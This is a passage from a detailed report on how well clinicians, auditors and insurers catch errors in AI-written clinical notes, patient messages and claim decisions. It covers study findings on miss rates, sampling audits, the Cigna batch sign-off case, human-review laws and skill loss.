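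Mismatches add to the work. In the audit of infants' charts, staff investigated about four disagreements for each error they found. Gartlehner and colleagues' two workflows disagreed on 22.8% of items, or about 34 per study. Since the two together were wrong on at most 20% of items, some disagreements must have been between two acceptable answers. Software can compare dates and doses easily, but it will flag many harmless differences in how people describe a symptom.

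Some tools try to strengthen visual checks by showing reviewers the source. *EviStreams* (2026) describes a system that shows each AI-extracted value beside the passage it came from. Schwartz and colleagues also required Copilot to supply a supporting passage for each score. In a pilot study in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (2025), researchers said that the AI's answers needed verification but helped them find the relevant part of a paper quickly. However, the AI chooses the passage. If a pathology report from March was corrected in April and the AI takes a wrong date from the March report, the quoted passage will match that date, and a reviewer who reads only the passage will approve it. Reviewers also see no passage for a fact the AI omitted.

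A clinic could re-enter only the fields where an error would do the most harm. For research reviews, the US Institute of Medicine recommended that at least two people independently extract numerical results and other critical data, according to Saldanha and colleagues. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, accepts AI-filled descriptive fields but calls for explicit human verification of critical values. A visual check could meet this less demanding standard. In a chart, an auditor might re-enter the allergies, current drugs and doses, then check the rest by eye.

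A second AI could do the re-entry faster than people. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports that the model extracted data from 11 papers in 3.5 hours, compared with 25 to 30 hours for people. If the clinic's records come from one model, a different model could process all 2,000 charts again, and staff would look only at the mismatches. Errors that both models make would stay hidden, and the models' mistakes may be related even if they come from different companies, so staff would still need to re-enter some of the charts on which the models agree.

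None of these experiments tested clinicians checking narrative notes. Angosta and colleagues acknowledge that their task was easy and that nurses deal with harder material, such as drug names and addresses, often in noisy places. A narrative note can't go through double entry in the usual sense, because two doctors who hear the same conversation will write different notes, and writing a second note would take far more time than the scribe saves. An auditor could still apply the principle by listing the drugs, doses, allergies and follow-up plans from the transcript before opening the AI's note. Anything on the list but not in the note would be a possible omission.

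## What clinicians catch and miss in AI-written notes and messages

The most direct test of how well clinicians check AI-written text used replies to patients. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit AI-drafted answers to 18 messages. Four of the drafts contained a serious error, and the doctors missed about two thirds of these on average. Their sensitivity (s) was therefore about 33%, lower than the 40% we used for weak reviewing in earlier examples.

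Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed this last error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that at least 13 doctors missed each error and only one addressed all four.

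Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least another 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that tracks how heavily its doctors edit AI drafts therefore can't assume that an edited draft has been checked. The doctors' confidence was also a poor sign that they had caught the errors, since 90% said after the exercise that they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

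Four errors are too few to estimate a general miss rate, because a different four might have been much easier or harder to spot. More than a fifth of the drafts contained an error, so doctors in ordinary practice, where errors are probably rarer, might miss a larger share. No patient depended on the replies, which may have made the doctors less careful. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how often they would have made the same mistakes, such as failing to recognise ketoacidosis, when writing replies themselves.

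Catching most of these errors required medical knowledge, while a chart auditor mainly compares an entry with its source. The misspelled medicine most resembles a chart error, and at least 13 doctors missed that too.

*For the record*, a review of ambient scribes by O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), suggests that omissions are harder to catch than other errors. However, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), points out that Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Four drafts are too few to settle the question, and the task was easier than it would be with a chart because the doctors had the patient's whole message in front of them. An auditor may have to find the missing fact in a long transcript.

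### Doctors given wrong diagnostic advice

Doctors can do better when warned about a particular piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors, all trained in using AI, worked through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put a serious error into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

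Reviewers who didn't know which doctors had received the warnings scored the doctors' reasoning. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This shows that the doctors without warnings could have reasoned better with the same patient information. The difference doesn't measure how much harm the wrong advice did, because both groups received it.

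The interval is wide, so the benefit could have been large or very small. The warnings also depended on other models recognising the errors, and deliberate errors may be easier to recognise than those a model makes by itself. In a chart audit, the rating models would also need the source.

### Edited hospital summaries

A discharge summary includes an account of the patient's stay, called the hospital course. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written hospital courses with those that doctors at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had written for the same patients. The study was a timed exercise before a planned pilot and used 100 admissions from December 2023.

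Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) did the editing. For each patient, they read the record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each account, without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written it. That limit was tight. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI scribe's draft, though that is a different kind of document.

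The residents changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the doctors'. Senior doctors, who also didn't know who had written each draft, then compared the edited versions in 200 paired ratings. They judged the doctor-drafted version to be freer of false statements in 52 comparisons and the AI-drafted one in 19, and saw no difference in 129. In 43 of the 52, the doctor-drafted version was only slightly better. The AI-drafted versions were more complete, and overall quality did not differ reliably.

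The residents edited the AI's accounts less and left slightly more false statements in them. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, links this to people's tendency to trust polished AI text. That may be part of the explanation, but the residents hadn't been told which text came from the AI, so an AI label can't have made them trust it. The AI drafts may also have contained more false statements to begin with. Small and colleagues measured how much text the residents changed, not how many errors each draft contained before editing, so we can't calculate s from their results.

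The error rate itself is out of date. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could not process a whole hospital record at once, so it worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models can read much more at once, and NYU Langone has since linked each fact in the AI's account to the note it came from.

A later system, *MedAgentBrief*, was tested on a working hospital ward from August to October 2025. It produced 384 hospital-course summaries for 11 doctors, who used 57% of them, with edits, in discharge summaries. The doctors gave feedback on 100. Stanford (2026), describing what appears to be the same pilot, reports that the summaries were safe and that doctors had lower burnout scores. Doctors' feedback can reveal only the errors they notice, so it cannot replace an independent check of the same summaries.

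### When review removed most errors

Human review can work very well. It cut the share of dictated notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8% in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which O´Kane and colleagues cite. The study followed 217 notes from two American health systems. Doctors dictated the notes, speech recognition software turned the recordings into text, professional transcriptionists edited the text, and the doctors reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared the text from each stage with their own careful transcript of the recording.

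| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors | Net reduction at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | – |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 91% |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 49% |

Of the 447 errors that disappeared, transcriptionists removed 427 before the doctor saw the text. An ambient scribe's draft usually goes straight to the doctor, so the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% is a poor guide to how well doctors' sign-off removes errors today.

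Transcriptionists edited text for a living and worked with the recording. The doctors returned to the note a median of 23 hours after it became available, and in one case almost five months later. Some seem to have barely read it. Transcriptionists leave a visible blank where they can't make out a word, and 16 of the signed notes still contained one. In three, the missing word was clinically significant. Both reviewers also missed an error in an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The software dropped "as needed", leaving a signed instruction for the patient to take it every four hours.

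The doctors' 49% is not directly comparable with the transcriptionists' 91%, because the doctors saw only the errors that a professional had already missed. They might have caught a larger share in a raw draft. But they were reading their own words, and many speech recognition errors are obvious, such as "cereal" for "serial", whereas an AI scribe's mistakes usually fit the sentence. Zhou and colleagues' annotators also missed errors. When two of them checked the same notes, each missed about a fifth of the errors that the other found, though most of these were minor slips in wording.

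This is the most encouraging evidence about human review for a clinic planning an audit. It suggests that a reviewer who has the source and whose main job is checking can remove most errors. The study can't show whether the transcriptionists' training, the recording or the dedicated time mattered most.

### Errors that doctors report in scribe notes

Ambient scribes produce longer and more varied errors than dictation software, and most counts of these errors come from the doctors who use the scribes. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the doctors' ratings of 356 of the drafts, or 4.7%.

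That share is close to the 5% audit in earlier examples, but the doctors did not choose the notes at random. The project team asked each doctor to rate 20 drafts over two days within a three-week period, enough to cover most of their clinic notes on those days. Despite reminders, the median doctor rated only 11. The doctors had volunteered for the pilot and rated their own notes without comparing them with a recording, typically about four hours after the visit. By then, a doctor can easily forget something the patient mentioned, especially if the draft left it out.

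The doctors scored each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. The table shows how many drafts had each kind of error.

| Error in the draft | Drafts affected | Severity 1 | Severity 2–3 | Severity 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 28 | 29 | 7 |
| Invention | 41 (11.5%) | 8 | 24 | 9 |
| Real information from the visit, wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 12 | 16 | 5 |
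| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error at level 4 or 5. One included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Omissions were the most common problem, but inventions were more often serious. O'Kane and colleagues cite other research with the same pattern, in which 44% of invented sentences and 16.7% of omissions could have caused major harm.

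If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 had a potentially serious error. Sampling error alone means the number could be anywhere from about 260 to 620. These figures are for drafts, and nobody compared the signed notes with recordings to see how many errors remained.

The pilot's editing data can't fill that gap. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the AI's words and left 14.9% of notes unedited, although technical problems limited these figures to 960 notes. Leaving a correct draft alone is the right decision, and doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. The variation between doctors is more worrying. On average, one changed 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Some of this must be style, but a hospital could start by checking the notes of doctors who change almost nothing.

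Surveys also can't show whether a doctor who corrects few notes has a good scribe or reads carelessly. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed British general practitioners in August 2025, including 141 who used a scribe. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their notes, 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

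Users in the survey most often reported more errors when several people were in the room (38%), when the patient had a complex history (35%) and when the patient's first language was not English (31%). These answers suggest where to look for errors.

### How the definition of an error changes the count

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) found errors in about a third of scribe notes, though that figure depends heavily on what its reviewers counted as an error. The researchers put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. They wrote 40 of the consultations themselves, and the rest were recorded British or American consultations, some played by actors. The lead author works at the company Composo, but the study evaluated none of the authors' own products.

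One AI model went through each note 12 times looking for possible errors. It proposed 13,678 and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then compared each of these with the note and the full transcript. They were instructed to reject a finding if they could reasonably defend rejecting it, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, which the researchers estimate represent about 265 separate errors after duplicates are removed. At least one error appeared in 177 notes (31.3%).

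The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. In one case, a doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The scribes also invented names, sexes and dates, partly because they had no access to a patient record. If these are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

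The researchers then tested how much the result depended on their instructions. They took 115 of the notes and had one of the models recheck the same possible errors against the same evidence, but more leniently, keeping any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

Human reviewers' standards vary too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine and agreed only a little more often than chance would predict. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently examined 250 possible omissions that software had found in 25 AI-written hospital courses. At least one clinician considered 141 of these meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful. They agreed that 24 of the 25 hospital courses contained at least one meaningful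 omission, so their disagreement was about which omissions mattered.

A second study cited by Fox and colleagues, from a scribe vendor, shows why s is hard to measure. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or they may have considered them too minor to report.

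In a sample audit, a change of reviewer could look like a change in the software. Suppose an AI scribe's note leaves out the doctor's advice to stay off work. One auditor counts this as an error and the next considers it trivial. If they differ on many such points, the measured error rate could double or halve when one replaces the other. A written definition of what counts as an error would reduce the problem, and having both auditors check a few of the same charts would show how much disagreement remained.

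Asking clinicians to confirm errors that someone else has flagged is a weak test of both the clinicians and the flags. In *One note in three*, one author, a doctor, upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a different sample. But the samples also contained 13 possible errors that the AI panel had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those genuine too. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that either nearly all the flags were right or clinicians tend to accept any flag they are shown.

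The definition also affects which errors seem most common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in scribe notes in earlier audits by people, but only 23.1% in the audit by Fox and colleagues. Their panel accepted few omissions as errors, often because it judged the missing fact unimportant or found it elsewhere in the note. The difference nearly disappears when omissions are measured as a share of notes. Fox and colleagues found them in 15.4% of notes, and the doctors in the California pilot reported them in 18%.

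None of this shows that AI notes are worse than the notes they replace. Fox and colleagues had no doctors' notes to compare them with. They cite a vendor's evaluation in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits, but the reviewers assessed this with a single yes-or-no question.

### The missing evidence on sampling

Most of these studies measure how many errors AI drafts contain or how much doctors edit them. Few measure how many errors remain after a doctor signs, which is what a clinic most needs to know. Fox and colleagues state that they did not measure sign-off. In October 2026, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg wrote in *From authoring to editing* that no study had measured whether trainee doctors catch the errors in AI notes they sign. Trainees may be the least able to catch them, since they are still learning what a good note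 contains. They also have the most to gain from relying on the AI scribe. In one evaluation that Raka and colleagues cite, resident doctors who used scribes saved 94 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time, compared with an average of 13 minutes for all users.

There is even less evidence on sample audits. The doctors who answered messages, judged diagnoses, edited hospital courses and signed dictated notes were all given every item to review. None of these studies varied the sampling rate to see whether people check more carefully when they check fewer records, and none followed the same reviewers for many months to see whether they came to catch a smaller share of errors. The California pilot lasted two months, and its ratings came from a few days of each doctor's work. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of unedited notes over time as a sign of declining vigilance, but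 they did not yet have that data.

A sample auditor might do better or worse than these doctors. The auditor's whole task is to find errors, whereas a doctor answering messages wants to answer them and move on. But the auditor usually hasn't met the patient and works on notes from which the doctor has already removed some of the obvious mistakes. A sensible range for s should therefore include the third of errors that doctors caught in messages and the half that they removed from dictated notes, but also higher values, because the transcriptionists' 91% suggests that a well-equipped auditor could do much better.

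The same figures give a rough idea of how much depends on the doctor who signs. Suppose 5.3% of the drafts at the clinic with 2,000 charts a week contain a potentially serious error, as in the California pilot. That is 106 drafts a week. If doctors catch a third of them, they sign 71 notes with the error still in place. A 5% audit that caught every error in its sample would then correct three or four of those. If doctors caught half instead, 18 fewer errors would get through each week, about five times as many as the audit would correct. The rates come from very different tasks, so only the rough proportions matter.

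A clinic could measure its doctors' catch rate as Zhou and colleagues did, by comparing both the AI draft and the signed note with the source. If a sample of drafts contained 40 errors and 24 remained in the signed notes, the doctors would have caught 40%. Auditors who read only the signed notes would find the 24 errors but couldn't tell whether the software made few mistakes or the doctors corrected many. The clinic would have to keep its drafts and recordings long enough to make the comparison, and its auditors would still miss some errors in both versions.

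## How volume, time limits, sign-off rules and lost practice weaken review

Reviewers can compare a record with its source only if they have time to open the source. That time depends on staffing, schedules and sign-off rules, which managers often set for reasons unrelated to errors. An organisation can therefore end up doing much less checking than it planned without anyone choosing to reduce it.

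### More records for the same reviewers

As in the insurer's case described earlier, a team that checks 100 records a week covers 10% of a weekly output of 1,000, but only 2% after AI raises output to 5,000. At three minutes a record, the audit takes five hours either way. The manager who bought the software was thinking about output, and the audit team still meets its target of 100, so no one has to approve the lower sampling rate.

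A manager who notices may insist on keeping the rate at 10%. Without more staff, the team can do that only by reading faster.

| Records a week | Share checked at three minutes each | Time per record if the team keeps checking 10% | Hours needed to check every record at three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 3 minutes | 50 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 90 seconds | 100 |
| 3,500 | 2.9% | 51 seconds | 175 |
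| 5,000 | 2% | 36 seconds | 250 |

Faster reading is harder to spot than a falling sampling rate, because the monthly report still shows that 10% of records were checked. It may not reduce the number of corrections either. Reviewers who catch 20% of the errors in 500 records correct slightly more than reviewers who catch 90% of the errors in 100. But if 1% of records are wrong, the hurried team will measure an error rate of 0.2%, and the manager will think the software makes only a fifth as many errors as it does.

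At three minutes each, reviewing all 5,000 records would take 250 hours a week, the full working time of more than six people. Three minutes may be too little, since clinicians in the simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a scribe's draft. That rate would bring the total to 375 hours. People who reviewed ChatGPT's extractions from research papers needed 13 minutes per paper, which would bring it to over 1,000 hours. Neither figure comes from a chart audit, but both suggest that an organisation whose output has grown fivefold can't return to full review without hiring.

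In 2026 work cited by Insurance Thought Leadership, the US standards agency NIST listed the difficulty of expanding human monitoring during rapid rollouts as a barrier to monitoring AI.

Doctors who use ambient scribes face similar time pressure, because their time for careful review must come from the time the scribe saves. In the study that GAO cites, scribes saved two minutes per appointment, or 40 minutes over a day of 20 appointments. If a clinic uses those minutes for two more visits, its doctors have two more notes to check and no extra time to check them. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026), a commentary by an analyst at a medical billing company, warns practices not to spend the saved time twice.

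### Batch sign-off at Cigna

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

According to their report, a system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. The system sent mismatches to the doctors, and former employees said the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds. An internal spreadsheet listed 121,000 refusals by another doctor in the two months, which at 1.2 seconds each comes to about 40 hours of work.

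Reviewing 300,000 claims at three minutes each would have taken 15,000 hours, or more than 40 doctors working full time for two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the system's development, told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. Former executives also said that processing an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. Requiring a doctor to review each refusal had thus protected patients partly because it made refusals expensive. If ProPublica's report is right, signing refusals in batches removed most of that expense.

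Cigna disputes the report. Its published rebuttal describes PxDx as simple code matching, without AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna adds that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles, and that doctors review the mismatches after the patient has had the treatment. In its formal answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, records Cigna's view that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. Cigna gave no other figure there. It stated that its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before approving a refusal.

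By August 2026, no court had decided how long the doctors spent on each request. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the lawsuit continue, but the judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true. On that assumption, the judge ruled that having an algorithm decide and a medical director push the button would not meet Cigna's promise that a medical director would decide. The judge also wrote that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

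Other parts of the ruling favoured Cigna. The judge dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves and found, on the evidence, that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six patients. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), lawyers were still questioning witnesses in August 2026. They proposed that arguments over whether the case could become a class action run until March 2027.

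If PxDx only matches codes, the case is not evidence of how often AI makes mistakes. It is still relevant to audits because a doctor nominally reviewed every refusal, a 100% sampling rate for the claims that most needed a check. Even by Cigna's account, the doctors mainly looked at codes and policies, so they could confirm that a diagnosis didn't match a test, but not whether the patient needed the test. ProPublica describes one patient, himself a doctor, whose vitamin D test Cigna refused to pay for. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer who read the medical record judged the test necessary.

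### Measuring reviewers by speed

Cigna's doctors reviewed more complicated requests one at a time, and the company tracked how long they took. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that a dashboard from early 2022 listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance and two to five minutes for most drug requests. Cigna described these as average times, but Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed cases there for over 15 years, understood them as maximums.

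The journalists worked out how the dashboard seemed to score each doctor. They multiplied the number of cases by the minutes listed for each type, then divided the total by the time the doctor had worked. This formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors, though Cigna said it might be wrong. A doctor who spends eight minutes on every four-minute case would score 50%. Cigna told Day to reach at least 70%, which would have allowed her just under six minutes for each four-minute case if she did nothing else.

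Day used her extra time to correct files that nurses had prepared. One nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of a patient's neck, but the injury was to the hip. Catching such an error did not raise her score. Day and another former medical director said that a doctor could finish quickly by pasting in a nurse's written refusal, a habit they said colleagues called "click and close".

Cigna said that it didn't allow doctors to rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations and that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing. It also said it regarded Day as a disgruntled former employee. Two other former medical directors agreed with Day that the dashboard showed the company valued speed, but nobody has published data on whether faster doctors made more mistakes.

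The nurses' files, like AI drafts, take one click to accept but more work to correct. A clinic that measures auditors by charts per hour would create the same incentive to accept. If an auditor spends three minutes on a clean chart and ten minutes on a chart with a suspected error, flagging ten charts in 100 takes 370 minutes. A colleague who flags none of the 100 finishes in 300 minutes and looks more productive.

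### When several people share responsibility

A wrong dose in an AI-written note may get past the doctor who signs it, the auditor who samples it and the vendor that supplied the software. Each has some reason to rely on the others. The doctor may expect the audit to find mistakes, the auditor may assume the doctor read the note, and both may trust the vendor's testing. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to do less when others share a duty.

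No experiment described so far has measured how much less carefully doctors check AI notes when they know a clinic audits them, but a small effect would be enough to cancel the benefit of a small audit. Suppose 100 drafts contain an error and doctors catch half, leaving 50. A 5% audit that catches every error in its sample would correct two or three of those. If the audit makes doctors slightly less careful, so that they catch only 47, it would correct about three of the remaining 53, leaving about 50 errors, the same as with no audit.

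Vendors may not notice weak review either. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, Pines and colleagues, 2026) says that vendors usually can't see a clinic's operational data and often rely on indirect signs, such as how much doctors use the product. By that measure, a doctor who signs every draft unread would seem satisfied. The paper also says that an inaccurate note can result from the model, a screen that makes review difficult or poor audio. The vendor and the clinic can therefore blame each other for an error. The researchers doubt that most American health organisations can currently do their own technical testing, so many depend on results from vendors and academic centres.

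McGuireWoods, a law firm that analysed AI-assisted billing in 2026, found that many vendor agreements make the customer solely responsible for complying with regulations. Some also require the customer to cover the vendor's losses if billing errors lead to a claim. A clinic may therefore be held responsible for software it cannot inspect or change.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that such arrangements can create an illusion of control, because people have responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They recommend naming who does each part of the oversight. For an ambient scribe, that might mean one person compares a sample of notes with recordings and another can suspend the software.

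Sharing the work also makes it harder for people to learn from their misses. Suppose a nurse corrects a wrong dose six weeks after an audit missed it. Unless someone looks up who audited the chart and tells them about the error, the auditor will go on believing the check was sound and have no reason to read the next chart differently.

Day asked her managers at Cigna how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and she said nobody would tell her. Appeals would have revealed only some of the mistakes anyway. A company document that ProPublica obtained estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 950 of every 1,000 wrong refusals would go unappealed.

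### Laws that require a person to review

Many laws respond to the risks of automation by requiring a human reviewer. The California statute in the Cigna case allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Another California law, AB 3030, has applied since January 2025 to clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. The clinic can leave these out if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

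The exemption applies if a provider has read the message, even if the provider missed errors in it. In the experiment with AI-drafted replies to patients, doctors missed about two thirds of the serious errors. A Californian clinic could have sent those replies without the AI notice, and patients would have had less reason to question them. But the exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message, and the doctors did catch about a third of the serious errors. The experiment didn't test how many patients would act on a notice, so we can't tell from it whether a notice or a fallible reader would keep them safer.

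Guidance on ambient scribes from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2025) recognises the problem more openly, warning, as Bala quotes it, that clinicians are prone to automation bias when they accept a scribe's output as accurate and complete. It also leaves clinicians responsible for the accuracy of the record. That gives doctors a strong reason to check, but those with no time between patients still can't check more thoroughly.

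Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. But the article sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch, so a hospital could comply without knowing what share its reviewers catch.

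Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Software that only drafts notes or suggests billing codes may not count as high-risk, in which case the article won't cover it.

### Laws that ask what the organisation knew

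In American billing law, by contrast, the False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to the federal government, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. According to McGuireWoods, a provider is liable for its software's mistake only if the false statement matters to the government's decision to pay and the provider knew of the problem or recklessly ignored it. Audit findings, error reports and records of staff overriding the software can become evidence of what the provider knew.

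The law gives clinics a reason to act on what a sample audit implies about the claims nobody checked. If auditors check 100 claims and find that eight overcharge the government, they can correct those eight, but the clinic now has reason to think that roughly 8% of the unchecked claims also overcharge. Ignoring those claims could look like reckless disregard, and a prosecutor could call avoiding audits deliberate ignorance.

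According to McGuireWoods, vendors advertise "clean" claim rates above 98%, meaning that payers almost always accept the claims without asking for corrections. These rates would be little help as a defence, because a payer can accept a claim that has the wrong code.

In a model bulletin adopted in December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners also told US insurers to expect questions from regulators about how they test, validate and audit their AI. By March 2026, 12 states were trying out a tool for gathering this information, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. An insurer that could report only that staff review 10% of decisions would be telling the examiner how much they checked, but not how many errors they caught.

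### Whether a weak human check is better than none

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules requiring a human reviewer can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on government use of algorithms. He says most research suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies also make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because a person is supposedly in control, and let vendors and agencies shift the blame for errors onto front-line staff.

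The second step matters most when the promise of review leads an organisation to accept worse software. A hospital might normally reject software that makes errors in more than 2% of notes, but accept a product with errors in 4% because a doctor will sign every note. If doctors catch a third of the errors, about 2.7% of signed notes will still contain one, which is more than if the hospital had kept its 2% limit and had no review. Doctors would have to catch at least half of the errors to make up for the worse software.

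Green's examples come largely from courts, policing and welfare, where officials judge an algorithm's prediction about a person, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Officials can't look up the answer to such a question, but a chart auditor can often look up the correct dose, so Green's first step is less secure for medical records. The transcriptionists who removed 91% of the serious errors from dictated notes had the recording and enough time, and reviewing was their job. His second step still applies wherever a hospital relies on review to justify buying software but has never measured the results of that review.

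Green doesn't propose leaving decisions to algorithms alone. He would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after a public review approved that justification. Under the same evidence requirement, a clinic would measure how many errors its doctors and auditors catch before it relied on their checks, for instance by planting errors, as a later section describes.

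There are also good reasons to keep rules that require a reviewer. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against risks that remain after technical measures, though they accept that it can fail easily and introduce its own errors. A named reviewer also gives patients someone to question. In the lawsuit against Cigna, patients could challenge batch sign-off because their plans and California law required a qualified person to make the decision. Without that requirement, a 1.2-second review would have been much harder to challenge.

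A rule requiring a reviewer can work together with a rule requiring evidence that review is effective. The first guarantees that someone is there, and the second discourages the organisation from giving that person an impossible job. The second is more demanding, because measuring the share of errors reviewers catch takes staff time away from checking records. A small practice could reasonably rely on measurements from similar clinics that use the same software, provided that its own reviewers get as much time and the same access to sources.

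### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers with enough time and clear duties may still get worse at finding errors if they no longer do the underlying work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine does it properly. The operator gradually loses the skill through lack of practice, but needs more skill than before when the machine fails, because the situation is then usually abnormal.

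Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, and that they relied on knowledge the next generation would have no chance to acquire.

Medical coding is changing in a similar way. At Your Health, software codes most visits, and people code only about 45,000 a year, probably including many of the difficult ones. Coders used to learn what a normal note looks like from hundreds of routine visits, and that knowledge helps them notice when a code doesn't fit.

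The most prominent evidence that medical AI can weaken skills comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

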